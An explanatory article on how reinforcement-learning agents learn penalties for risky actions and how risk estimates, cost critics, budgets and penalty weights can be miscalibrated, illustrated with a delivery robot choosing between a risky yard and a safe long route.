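# How AI Agents Learn Penalties for Risky Actions, and How Those Penalties Become Miscalibrated

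## What penalties, costs and risk estimates are

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to good results. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. At each step the agent observes a state (for a delivery robot, its position, its load and what its cameras pick up), chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. The environment then moves to a new state, partly by chance. The agent chooses its actions using a rule called a policy, which gives each state an action or a probability for each available action. Researchers call this setup a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the odds of the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

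Since an action may pay off late, the agent adds up rewards over time and usually counts later ones for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the discounted return is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

so that with γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 two steps away counts as 0.81. Training changes the policy so as to raise the expected return, which is the average over everything that chance might do.

An agent that learns by trial and error can do harm while it learns, and its policy may get high reward precisely because it accepts an occasional collision. A common remedy is to have the agent learn from past outcomes how much harm an action tends to cause, and subtract a penalty for that harm from the action's value. Whether the agent then behaves sensibly depends on several quantities that people often call "risk" without distinguishing them, and each can be wrong while the others are right.

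### A robot with two routes

Suppose that a delivery robot can take a shortcut through a busy yard or go the long way round. A clean trip through the yard gains 1 and a collision loses 50. The long route is worth 0. The true probability of a collision in the yard is 1%, so the shortcut is worth on average

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 50 = 0.49

a trip, and the robot should take it. Over 10,000 trips it can expect 9,900 clean ones and 100 collisions, for a total of 9,900 − 5,000 = 4,900.

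If the probability of a collision is p, the shortcut is worth (1 − p) − 50p, or 1 − 51p, which reaches zero at p = 1/51, about 1.96%. This is the break-even risk, the probability of harm at which the risky action is worth as much as the safe one. The denominator is 51 rather than 50 because a robot that collides also misses out on the 1 it would have earned. For any gain g and loss L, against a safe alternative worth nothing, the break-even risk is g/(g + L).

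The robot does not know the true probability that an action leads to harm, so it acts on its own figure, called a risk estimate, which can be too high or too low. If the true probability is 1% but the robot estimates 4%, it values the yard at 1 − 2.04 = −1.04 a trip and goes the long way, giving up an average of 0.49 a trip. This is over-caution: the robot avoids an action whose real risk is below the break-even risk. If the yard gets busier and the true probability rises to 4% while the robot's estimate stays at 1%, it crosses the yard expecting to gain 0.49 a trip but loses an average of 1.04. This is under-caution, which is hard to detect from the robot's own trips because 96 in 100 still end without harm.

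An estimate can also be wrong without doing damage. A robot that estimates the risk at 1.9% when it is really 1% is off by nearly double, but it still takes the shortcut, as it should. With these two routes and these stakes, the choice depends only on whether the estimate is above or below 1.96%. With different stakes, the same error may lead to the wrong choice.

### From hazard to penalty

A hazard is a real possibility of harm in the environment, whether or not the agent knows about it. In the yard, the hazards are the people and carts that cross the robot's path. Safety engineers use the word in nearly the same way. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers should argue that an AI system is safe, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm and a "hazardous event" as an event that can cause harm, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts events and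 activities themselves as hazards. Under either definition, a robot can face a hazard it knows nothing about.

The cost is the number that the system records when something harmful happens. In the example, a collision has a cost of 1 and anything else has a cost of 0, but designers can choose other schemes. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, uses an all-or-nothing cost for hitting a solid obstacle, but it also has costs that grow as the agent moves deeper into a hazard region or rises further above a permitted height. With an all-or-nothing cost, a graze and a hard crash are recorded as the same number. The system also records no cost for harm that its sensors miss, such as when the robot scratches a glass door without tripping its bumper.

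Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a designer who combines cost and reward, for example by giving a robot a reward of −50 for a collision, must guess the right trade-off before training, with no way to check the guess against the safety he wants. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing. They also conjecture that a learned cost carries over to new tasks better than a learned reward, because "do not strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building or delivering. They consider the objection that a badly designed cost is no safer than a badly designed reward, so that separating the two only moves the problem, and reply that methods for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs. That seems right, but a learned cost would still leave out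 any harm, such as a scratch on a glass door, that the people who supply the data haven't noticed.

The penalty weight is the factor that says how much reward one unit of cost is worth. It is 50 here, so one collision weighs as much as fifty clean deliveries. The penalty is what the agent subtracts from the action's value, usually the estimated cost times the penalty weight. For a robot with the correct estimate:

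- expected reward of the shortcut: 0.99
- estimated cost: 0.01 collisions a trip
- penalty: 50 × 0.01 = 0.50
- value after the penalty: 0.49

A robot that estimates a 4% chance of collision and has a weight of 50 subtracts 2.00, and so does a robot that estimates 1% and has a weight of 200. Both avoid the yard, so an observer who sees only that choice cannot tell whether a robot has a mistaken estimate or a heavy weight. The difference matters when fixing the robot, because better collision data would correct the 4% estimate but would not change the weight.

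In this example the estimated cost and the risk estimate are the same number, because a trip has at most one collision and a collision has a cost of 1. The two differ on longer jobs. A robot that crosses several yards may collide three times, for a total cost of 3, whereas a probability never exceeds 1. In such cases the agent needs to predict the total future cost, usually with a cost critic, a learned function that predicts the future cost of an action in a given state.

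"Risk" is a broader term than "risk estimate". The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm, as does the international standard for safety engineers. A risk estimate covers only the probability. A 1% chance of a scratched bumper and a 1% chance of a broken leg give equal risk estimates, so the cost or the weight has to account for the difference in severity.

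### Chance, ignorance and calibration

Aleatoric uncertainty is chance in the environment itself, which more experience does not remove. Suppose that a child runs out from behind a parked van, without warning, on one trip in a hundred. A robot with years of records may know this rate exactly, but it still cannot predict which trip will end in a collision.

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty from lack of data, which more experience would reduce. Suppose a new robot has made 20 trips through the yard, all clean. The probability of that record is 0.99²⁰, about 82%, if the true risk is 1% per trip, and 0.96²⁰, about 44%, if it is 4%. The record favours the lower figure, but by less than two to one, and the right choice at 1% is the opposite of the right choice at 4%. A few hundred more trips would largely settle which figure is correct.

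*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the environment with separate terms for what the agent doesn't know and for randomness. The next state is f*(x, a) + w, where x is the current state and a is the action. The function f* is fixed but unknown to the agent, which can learn it from data, while w is random noise that changes at every step. A single risk estimate of 1% doesn't separate these two sources of uncertainty, so it could be based on ten thousand trips or on a guess.

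Risk estimates are calibrated when predicted harm matches actual harm. For example, 2% of the trips that a robot rates at a 2% risk of collision should end in one. A single trip cannot show whether the robot's estimates are calibrated, so a collision after an estimate of 1% does not prove the estimate wrong.

### Penalties, prohibitions and dislike of variance

People call agents "cautious" even when they work on quite different principles. To see the difference, suppose there is a third route, a covered arcade closed to everyone else, where the robot can't hit anybody. Half the time, the gate at the far end is open and the robot gains 1.2. The other half of the time, it has to turn back, delivers late and loses 0.8. The arcade is worth 0.2 on average.

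| Route | Average value | Variance | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yard (shortcut) | 0.49 | 25.75 | −12.38 |
| Arcade | 0.20 | 1.00 | −0.30 |
| Long route | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robot with a correctly learned penalty goes through the yard, because that route is still worth the most after the deduction for collisions. A robot with a hard rule against every route where a collision can happen takes the arcade, however much the yard earns. A robot that penalizes all variance, by subtracting half of it from the average earnings, takes the long route. It avoids the arcade, even though no one can be hurt there, because late deliveries make that route's earnings uneven.

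A large enough reward can outweigh a penalty, but not a hard rule. If the robot carries urgent medicine and a clean trip gains 10, the break-even risk rises to 10/60, or nearly 17%, so a penalised robot will cross the yard at a collision risk of 4% or even 15%. Bista (2026) warns in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* that an agent may accept a collision with a penalty of 100 if it expects to earn more elsewhere. Engineers can enforce a hard rule with a shield, a module that blocks or alters unsafe actions before they happen. But a shield needs a model or a list of what is unsafe, and a rule against every possible collision would keep the robot in its depot whenever there is traffic outside. The choice between a penalty and a hard rule depends on the harm. A hard rule suits harms that few people would want a robot to weigh against deliveries, such as a child's death, and a penalty is enough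 for minor damage, such as a scratched crate.

Dislike of variance has a longer history as a notion of risk. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that economists sometimes use "risk" to mean just this variability, while safety engineers use it to mean the probability of an event and its consequences. Penalizing variance is a poor way to prevent harm. Ray and colleagues object that a limit on the variance of return mixes up how well the agent does its task with how safely it does it, as happens in the arcade. Variance can also fall as harm becomes more likely. In the yard it is 51² × p(1 − p), which is greatest when the probability of a collision is one half and falls to zero when a collision is certain. Measures that use only the bad tail of outcomes, which Bista recommends where rare failures matter, avoid this second problem, but someone still has to specify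 which outcomes are harms and which are only late parcels.

### The constrained decision problem

The company that runs the robot may have a good idea of how many collisions it will tolerate, even if it doesn't know how many deliveries a collision is worth. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) illustrates the difference with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer sets the fine and finds out afterwards how often the car crashes. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

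The acceptable figure is the cost budget, the largest average cost that the agent is allowed to incur. With a budget the task becomes a constrained Markov decision process. Write π for a policy, r for reward, c for cost, E for the average over chance when the agent follows π, and d for the budget. The problem is then to choose π so as to

maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d.

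The agent should maximize its expected reward while keeping its expected cost within the budget. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one variant, which discounts future rewards but not future costs. This makes sense when a collision next week is as bad as one today.

If the robot can choose only between the yard and the long route, and its budget is 0.005, or one collision in 200 trips, then crossing the yard every time exceeds the budget, because its expected cost is 0.01. Always taking the long route has zero cost but earns no reward. The best policy is to choose between the two by a coin toss on each trip, which uses exactly the whole budget and gives an expected reward of 0.495.

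No fixed penalty weight reliably produces this policy. The robot always crosses the yard if the weight is below 99, because the yard is then worth more than the long route, and never crosses it if the weight is above 99. At exactly 99 the routes tie, so every mixture of them scores the same, including crossing the yard every time, which uses twice the budget. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) proves more generally that even the ideal weight (called a Lagrange multiplier when a procedure adjusts it to meet a budget) may not recover the constrained optimum once it is fixed in a single reward. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) reaches a related result for a wider class of goals. A fixed weight therefore can't always replace a budget. According to the 2020 essay, however, randomisation is hard to defend in fields such as autonomous driving, where somebody will have to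 account for the decision.

A budget on average cost also doesn't guarantee that each action is safe. On days when the coin flip selects the yard, the people there face the full 1% risk. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* points out that a policy can stay within its budget and still take unsafe individual actions. It proposes a separate limit on each action, which tightens or loosens depending on the remaining budget and time. Ray and colleagues list other versions, which cap the probability that total cost exceeds some level, or the average cost in the worst few per cent of cases. They add that the constrained problem defines which policies are acceptable but doesn't provide a way to stay within the budget while the agent is still learning. At that stage, the robot doesn't yet know that the yard's risk is 1%.

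## How an agent learns penalties from past outcomes

The delivery robot hits a cart at the far end of the yard because of a choice it made earlier, when it turned in at the gate. Nothing harmful happened at the gate, so the recorded penalty for turning in is 0. The robot can learn the right penalty for that turn only if it assigns some of the collision's penalty to the earlier actions on its path.

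### How blame travels back

One method is to wait for the end of the trip, add up the costs and count the total against every action on the way. It is simple, but the robot learns nothing until the trip ends, and one trip's total depends heavily on luck. A common alternative is temporal-difference learning, which moves each prediction towards the prediction made one step later. Let C(s, a) be the cost critic's prediction of discounted future cost when the agent takes action a in state s. The agent acts, records a cost c, arrives in the next state s′ and picks an action a′ there. The prediction then changes by the rule

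C(s, a) ← C(s, a) + α[c + γC(s′, a′) − C(s, a)]

The target is c + γC(s′, a′), the cost the agent just observed plus the discounted predicted cost of the next step. Each update moves the old prediction a fraction α of the way to the target, where the step size α is between 0 and 1.

Suppose the robot's path through the yard has three steps: from the gate to a parked van, from the van to a crossing point, and from the crossing point into a cart. The penalties for these steps are 0, 0 and 1. Every prediction starts at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The robot collides on three trips in a row, which keeps the arithmetic short.

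On the first trip, the targets at the gate and the van are both 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0, so those predictions stay at 0. The target at the crossing is 1, and the prediction there moves halfway to it, reaching 0.5. On the second trip, the crossing's prediction of 0.5 makes the target at the van 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the prediction at the van rises to 0.225. On the third trip, the target at the gate is 0 + 0.9 × 0.225 = 0.2025, and the prediction there rises from 0 to 0.101.

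| Predicted cost | Gate | Van | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After one collision | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After two collisions | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After three collisions | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |

If every trip ended in a collision, the predictions for the gate, the van and the crossing would approach 0.81, 0.9 and 1. But the gate's prediction doesn't change until the third collision. The robot can learn from fewer collisions by storing the trip and updating the predictions from the last step backwards. A single collision then moves the crossing to 0.5, the van to 0.225 and the gate to 0.101. Many deep-learning agents use an approach between these two, storing past steps in a memory called a replay buffer and training on random draws from it.

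In the real yard, only 1% of crossings end in a collision, so the prediction at the crossing should settle near 0.01. The step size determines how much a single collision changes that prediction. With a step size of 0.5, one collision raises it to about one half and each clean trip halves it again, so it never settles. With a step size of 0.01, one collision adds only about 0.01, but the critic needs hundreds of trips to learn the risk.

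### Total cost or the chance of failure

A cost critic can predict how much harm is coming or whether the agent will fail at all. The second idea goes back at least to 2005, when *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2011) first appeared. Geibel and Wysotzki defined risk as the probability of entering an "error state" and showed that an agent can learn it as a second value function, separate from the one for reward. Their algorithm weighted the two functions to look for a good policy whose risk stayed below a user-chosen threshold. They tested it on a feed tank with random inflow, upstream of a distillation column.

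Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, built the deep-learning version, with a neural network as the critic. Their critic, Q, satisfies

Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) γE[Q(s′, a′)]

where I(s) is 1 if the state is unsafe and 0 otherwise. Once the agent has failed, the second term drops out, so a failure counts only once and Q stays between 0 and 1. A failure critic thus suits harms that end the job, such as a fall that breaks the robot, while a total-cost critic suits scrapes and dents that can happen again and again.

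When the discount factor is below 1, a failure critic's output is lower than the true probability of a future failure. With a discount factor of 0.9, the equation gives a certain collision three steps ahead a value of 0.9³, or 0.729. If the true risk in the yard is 2.5%, a perfectly trained critic returns 1.8% from three steps away. A limit set at the break-even risk of 1.96% would then let the robot in, even though the true risk is above that limit. Srinivasan and colleagues use the discount to limit how far back the failure signal travels, and they tune it for each task together with the threshold.

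The prediction for an action also depends on what the agent does afterwards. Early in training, an agent acts almost at random, so even a careful move into the yard may come just before a reckless one. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that a critic trained on all of this experience becomes too pessimistic, because it rates the careful move as risky too. (This pessimism is an accident of the data, whereas a conservative critic is designed to overestimate risk.) They therefore use the critic to block actions that it rates above a threshold, and train it on the resulting behaviour. Careful moves are then followed by other careful moves, so their risk ratings fall.

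The critic needs examples of failures to learn to predict them, so training has two phases. The agent first practises where failures are tolerable, such as in a simulator, and tries actions with predicted risk just below the threshold because they show most clearly where the boundary lies. It then learns a harder task while the critic blocks actions above the threshold. If every action is blocked, the agent takes the one with the lowest predicted risk.

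All the tests were in simulation. One closely resembles the robot's choice between two routes, because the agent could either cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a long way round. It went round when the threshold was 5% and took the bridge when the threshold was 20%. Its rate of falls while learning was about 1%. In another test, a four-legged robot that had practised at 0.3 metres per second and then learned to run at 0.4 fell about 5% of the time, and an agent without the critic fell roughly three times as often. In the third, a robotic hand turned a cube. The agent with the critic dropped the cube least but performed worse than the unconstrained agent, and Srinivasan and colleagues call its policy on this task overly cautious.

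They also prove that every policy tried in the second phase stays within the threshold, but the proof needs strong assumptions that they did not impose in the experiments. The critic must be exact, and the practice data must cover everything the agent meets later. The cube task may not meet the second condition, since it required larger turns than the hand had practised. The proof also assumes that any action that can lead directly to failure does so with a probability above the threshold. A yard with a 1% risk of collision breaks that assumption for any threshold of 1% or more, so the proof does not cover rare accidents of this kind.

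### Intrinsic fear and the forgetting of catastrophes

Practice with failures only helps if the agent retains what it learned from them. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018, revised from a 2016 version) observed that deep reinforcement learning agents often forget. It studied the deep Q-network, or DQN, a neural network that predicts the future reward of each action. DQNs learned to avoid catastrophes and later went back to causing them, repeatedly, for as long as training continued.

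Lipton and colleagues argue that attaching a very large negative reward to a catastrophe won't keep an agent from repeating it, because of how the agent's network learns. Suppose the robot's replay buffer holds its last 1,000 trips. After a few collisions the robot starts to avoid the yard, and 1,000 trips later the buffer contains no collisions. It then makes no difference whether the deleted records carried a reward of −50 or −5,000, because the network no longer trains on them. Its weights keep changing to fit the remaining data, and its prediction for the yard can drift until the yard seems worth entering again. An agent that keeps a separate table entry for every state doesn't have this problem, because updating one entry leaves the others unchanged. For a network, keeping every past trip in the buffer doesn't solve the problem either, because collisions become a vanishing share of the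 data as the robot gets better at avoiding them.

Intrinsic fear is a learned penalty with its own protected memory. A second network, the fear model F, predicts the probability that a catastrophe will follow within a fixed number of steps, called the fear radius. The designer only needs to identify which states are catastrophes, and can do so after they occur.

When an episode ends in a catastrophe, the agent puts the last few states before it into a danger buffer and the earlier states into a safe buffer. The fear radius sets how many states count as dangerous. With a radius of 5 and a collision on the twentieth turn, the five states before the collision count as dangerous and the first fifteen as safe. If the episode was shorter than the radius, all of its states count as dangerous. The agent never deletes anything from the danger buffer, which is feasible because catastrophes are infrequent.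 After each turn, it trains F on a sample drawn half from the danger buffer, labeled 1, and half from the safe buffer, labeled 0. This even split ensures that F keeps training on dangerous states, but it also pushes F's output above the real frequency of harm when harm is rare.

The penalty enters through the learning target of the DQN. Ordinarily, the value of an action moves towards the reward just received plus the (discounted) value of the best next action. With intrinsic fear the target becomes

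r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

where the maximum is over the next actions a′, and λ is the fear factor, a penalty weight under another name. (Lipton and colleagues leave the discount factor out of this formula.) If r is 1, the best next action is worth 10, λ is 40 and F puts the danger at 0.2, the target falls from 11 to 3. When the episode ends, the target is simply r − λ. They raised λ gradually from zero, because they found that training was more stable that way.

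The agent receives the penalty in every dangerous state it passes through, so a larger fear radius increases the total penalty on the way to a catastrophe, even if λ stays the same. A designer who changes either the radius or λ should recheck the other.

Subtracting a penalty from the target changes what the agent is trying to achieve, so Lipton and colleagues ask how much reward it can lose as a result. Write η(π) for the average reward per step under a policy π, π* for the best policy without fear, and π̃ for the best policy with it. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and π* is in the danger zone with probability at most ε, then

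η(π*) ≥ η(π̃) ≥ η(π*) − λε

With the penalty included, the old best policy π* scores at least η(π*) − λε, because it loses at most λ on a fraction ε of its steps. The new best policy must score at least as well under the same rule, and removing its penalties can only raise its score, so it also scores at least η(π*) − λε without them. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the fear penalty lowers the score by at most 0.005 per step.

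The theorem depends on ε being small. That is a reasonable assumption for a cliff edge, which a good policy avoids, but not for the yard, which the best policy crosses on every trip. If the robot spends a third of its steps in the yard and the whole yard counts as dangerous, then with λ = 50 the bound allows a loss of nearly 17 per step, when the robot can earn at most 1 per step. The bound is therefore useful only for hazards that a competent agent hardly ever goes near, not for risks worth taking.

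A second theorem bounds the average loss caused by errors in the fear model. The bound shrinks as the number of training examples grows, and it increases with λ and the complexity of the model. Planning with a shorter horizon than the true one can reduce the damage from a poor fear model, but it adds a loss that more data does not remove. The proof assumes that the distribution of states the agent visits is fixed. In practice, each change in the fear model changes the agent's behaviour and hence the states it visits, so an appendix adds a further term to the bound.

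The experiments began with a toy problem called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a slope between 0 and 1, moves 0.01 left or right each turn with some random noise, and earns more the higher she stands. The episode ends if she falls off either end. The solution is to climb to a certain height and stay near it. The DQN found a good policy quickly, but with further training it began always moving right and falling off the edge. With a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40, every intrinsic-fear agent stopped falling within 14 runs.

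In Cart-Pole, an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. A short fear radius gave erratic results. In some runs the agent survived for millions of steps, and in others it had many catastrophes. Lipton and colleagues found that in the bad runs F was above zero only in the last five moves before a fall, so the penalty was accurate but came too late for any action to save the pole. In the better runs F was often between 0.1 and 0.5, so the agent could tell mild danger from certain danger and turn back in time. They settled on a radius of 20.

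They also tested three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe, with a radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5. In Asteroids, the fearful agent scored higher and died less. In Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road, the plain DQN scored nothing in several thousand episodes, while the fearful agent learned to cross. In Seaquest, an underwater shooting game, the fearful agent earned much more reward but lost lives at about the same rate as the plain DQN. Lipton and colleagues suspect that it had learned to gain points by sacrificing lives. A penalty allows an agent to make that trade, so the higher score doesn't show that the agent became safer.

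Lipton and colleagues also tried a DQN that trained on catastrophic states more often than chance. This should have kept it from forgetting them, but it did no better than the plain DQN, which complicates the explanation in terms of forgetting. They conclude that the danger zone itself is necessary. More likely, intrinsic fear works both because it preserves the record of catastrophes and because it starts to penalise the agent several steps before one occurs.

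### Rules that never forgive

Another way to stop an agent forgetting is to use a rule under which a bad outcome counts for ever. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, argued that the expected value can be a treacherous guide for decisions, and proposed a counterpart to Q-learning that minimises the worst-case total cost instead. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the rule in terms of reward:

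Q̂(s, a) ← min[Q̂(s, a), r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′)]

An action's value can go down but never up. The update uses no step size or averaging, so one bad outcome is enough to set the value. The survey repeats an example of Heger's in which this rule looks attractive. Apart from a discounted part that is the same for both, one policy earns 311 on average but 44 at worst, and another earns 310 every time. Many people would accept an average that is 1 lower to avoid the risk of earning 266 less.

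Ameloot (2016), in *On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability*, took the idea further by dropping amounts altogether. His algorithm, A-learning, uses a yes-or-no "aversive signal". It starts by allowing every action and permanently removes an action the first time it brings an aversive signal. If a state has no allowed actions left, the algorithm also removes the action that led there. On the three-step path through the yard, where driving on is the only option at each point, the collision rules out driving on from the crossing. On the next trip, the agent stops at the crossing, and the algorithm rules out driving on from the van. On the third trip, it rules out driving on from the gate. Blame reaches the gate in three trips, as it did under the temporal-difference rule, but with one collision instead of three.

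Ameloot argues against averaging with a two-action task. One action always earns 1. The other alternates between earning 5 for 800 tries and losing 10 for 800 tries. When he simulated Q-learning with a constant step size of 0.25, its estimate for the second action never settled. A-learning removes that action at the first loss. It only removes actions from the allowed set, which is finite, so the set must eventually stop changing. Ameloot also proves that if a policy is certain to avoid every aversive signal, A-learning never deletes it.

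That guarantee is useful when a completely safe policy exists and harm is intolerable, but it suits the yard poorly. At a true risk of 1%, a robot that stops crossing after its first collision will have that collision on its hundredth trip, on average. By then it has earned 99 and lost 50. It takes the long route from then on, so its expected total is 49, while a robot that kept crossing could expect 4,900 over 10,000 trips. Half of the robots that follow this rule will have abandoned the yard by their sixty-ninth trip. At a true risk of 4%, the rule does better than continuing to cross. The first collision then comes after 25 trips on average and leaves the robot down 26, while one that kept crossing would expect to lose 10,400 over 10,000 trips. The rule works very well when the risk is above break-even and very badly when it is below, but it treats both cases the same way because it doesn't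 count clean trips.

One bad outcome can also rule out an action in other situations. Ameloot's agent represents each situation as a set of features, such as "wet ground" or "carts nearby", and a bad outcome removes the action for every feature present. After one collision in the yard on a rainy morning, "drive on" would be removed for wet ground as well as for the yard. The robot could then drive on over wet ground elsewhere only where that action remained available for some other feature. If the long route carries even a slight risk, the robot will eventually have a collision there too and be left with no permitted route. Ameloot defines an optimal agent as one that avoids aversive signals forever, with no separate reward, so lost deliveries matter only if the designer makes lateness an aversive signal too, which would forbid it as strictly as a collision.

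According to García and Fernández, a 2003 study by Gaskett tested Heger's worst-case rule in a world with cliffs and random slips and found it so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good. Gaskett proposed a compromise that blended the best and worst next actions. With equal weights, it was as pessimistic as Heger's rule, although the agent sometimes reached its goal. Heger also described a variant that ignores outcomes rarer than a chosen probability. Mihatsch and Neuneier, in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2002), called the worst-case criterion "typically too restrictive".

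### What recent critics changed

The deep critics that followed returned to averaging, so a trip without harm can lower a prediction just as a collision can raise it. They also keep the prediction of harm separate from the value of the task. García and Fernández had objected that including risk in an action's value obscures what the action is actually worth, and the objection applies equally to intrinsic fear. With separate critics, a designer can inspect the estimated risk and reuse it when the task changes. The critic of Srinivasan and colleagues also avoids forgetting, because their published procedure updates only the policy in the second phase. As a result, the critic cannot learn about new hazards during that phase.

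Any failure critic that learns by temporal differences also faces a problem that García and Fernández raised. The agent has to visit error states repeatedly, which in their examples means crashing helicopters and bankrupting companies. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) reduces the need for such failures by starting from written safety rules. The rules give the probability that the next move is safe, and the critic uses these probabilities to learn how likely a whole manoeuvre, such as driving to the next junction, is to finish safely. Its update target is the probability that the present move is safe, multiplied by 1 if the manoeuvre ends there and by the critic's next prediction if it continues. Since a manoeuvre always unfolds the same way once the agent has chosen it, the critic can learn from data gathered under any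 choice of manoeuvres. This removes much of the pessimism that reckless early behaviour caused in the 2020 critic.

Ascari and colleagues tested the method in a simulated city where pedestrians block the shortest path during school hours. On one map, the agent had a 30% chance at each step of repeating its previous move instead of the one it chose, so braking late might fail. On that map, the method cut safety violations by 75% when the critic learned during the task and by 98% when it had trained beforehand, compared with a shield that checked only the next move. On a larger map, the one-move shield also had few violations, but the agent using it never learned to reach the goal.

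These differences are large and averaged over ten runs, but the conditions were favourable because the rules were correct, the sensors made no errors and the manoeuvres were supplied in advance. Ascari and colleagues object that the 2020 critic treats every failure as the end of an episode, when one car can bump another and drive on. Their own test episodes also end at the first violation, so the experiments don't show how the new critic performs when harm is repeated. The critic's score also covers only the period up to the end of the manoeuvre, so a robot that arrives safely at a junction where every exit is dangerous still scores well.

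## How heavily a penalty should weigh

A robot can estimate the risk in the yard correctly and still choose the wrong route if the penalty weight is wrong. If a designer raises the collision loss from 50 to 200 as a precaution, the break-even risk falls from 1.96% to about 0.5% (1/201). The robot then takes the longer route, even though it correctly estimates the risk at 1%.

If the real damage from a collision is only 50, the robot now gives up an average of 0.49 per trip. If the damage is 200, the long route is right and the old weight was too low.

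The right weight also depends on the units of the reward. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) points out that multiplying every reward in a task by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the ideal weight ten times larger. Suppose the robot's owners measure reward in pence earned instead of deliveries, at 100 pence a delivery, but leave the weight at 50. The break-even risk rises from 1.96% to 100/150, or 67%.

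### Counting caution twice

If the engineer who trains the critic rounds its estimate up from 1% to 1.5%, as designers often do when data are scarce, the robot still takes the shortcut. It also takes the shortcut if the estimate stays at 1% and the engineer who sets the weight raises the loss from 50 to 75. If both engineers add their margins, the robot goes the long way round.

| Risk estimate | Collision loss | Break-even risk | Value of the shortcut | Route |
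|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 1.96% | 0.49 | Yard |
| 1.5% | 50 | 1.96% | 0.235 | Yard |
| 1% | 75 | 1.32% | 0.24 | Yard |
| 1.5% | 75 | 1.32% | −0.14 | Long route |

The margins multiply, so two increases of 50% raise the penalty by a factor of 2.25, from 0.50 to 1.125, which is more than a clean trip earns. Two increases of 41% would be enough to stop the robot from taking the shortcut, as would three of 26% if someone also recorded each collision as a loss of 1.26. An engineer who checks one margin with the other figures at their correct values will find that the robot still crosses the yard, so reviewing each part separately can miss the problem.

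Adding two margins can be justified if collisions are both more frequent and more damaging than the records suggest. The correct figures may then be 1.5% and 75, and the robot should stay out of the yard. But using both margins for the same worry, such as that the next collision might hurt a child, counts it twice. That worry is about severity and belongs in the weight. A team can avoid this mistake by keeping the estimate and the loss at their best values and adding a single, recorded margin at the end.

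### Can a large enough penalty guarantee safety?

Some designers avoid the question of the right weight by making the penalty for failure enormous. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, give this practice its best theoretical support. They consider an agent that must never enter certain failure states, and call the set of states from which it can avoid failure forever the viability kernel. A robot rolling towards a wall too fast to brake has already left the kernel, even though it hasn't hit anything yet. The argument runs as follows:

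1. The agent starts inside the viability kernel, so some policy never fails.
2. The environment is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result.
3. Once the agent leaves the kernel, it fails within T steps, whatever it does.
4. Rewards are bounded, so the agent can earn only a limited amount on its way to failure.
5. The agent finds a policy that is exactly optimal for the reward minus the penalty.
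6. Therefore, above some finite penalty, the agent never fails, and it earns as much as any safe policy could.

Raising the penalty further does no harm on these premises, because an agent that never fails never pays it.

The size of the sufficient penalty comes from comparing the most that the agent can get by leaving the kernel with the least that it can get by staying. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the worst position inside the kernel is worth 0. An agent that leaves can earn 1 at once and 1 at every step until it fails, and then pays the penalty P, discounted over T steps. Leaving is never worthwhile if

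P > [(1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + 1/γ] / γ^T

With γ = 0.9 and failure at most 10 steps away, a penalty of 23 is enough. If failure can be 50 steps away, the formula requires about 2,150, because discounting shrinks a penalty more the further away it is. Massiani and colleagues therefore recommend penalising the earliest state from which failure is certain, rather than the failure.

The required penalty also depends on how the designer rewards the task. In one of their examples, a satellite must reach a target orbit without crashing or drifting out of radio range. If it earns a reward only for resting at the target, any penalty above zero keeps it safe. If it earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends near the target height, at any speed, the penalty must be at least 111, because a satellite that shoots past the target on its way to failure still collects rewards.

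*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) describes a car learning to overtake. An accident gives a return of −r, and any other outcome gives a return between −1 and 1. Accidents with probability p lower the average return by pr. If that amount is small, the car may do better by accepting some accidents to complete more overtakes. To keep the probability of an accident down to p, the designer must therefore make r much larger than 1/p. Limiting accidents to one in a billion manoeuvres requires a penalty well above a billion.

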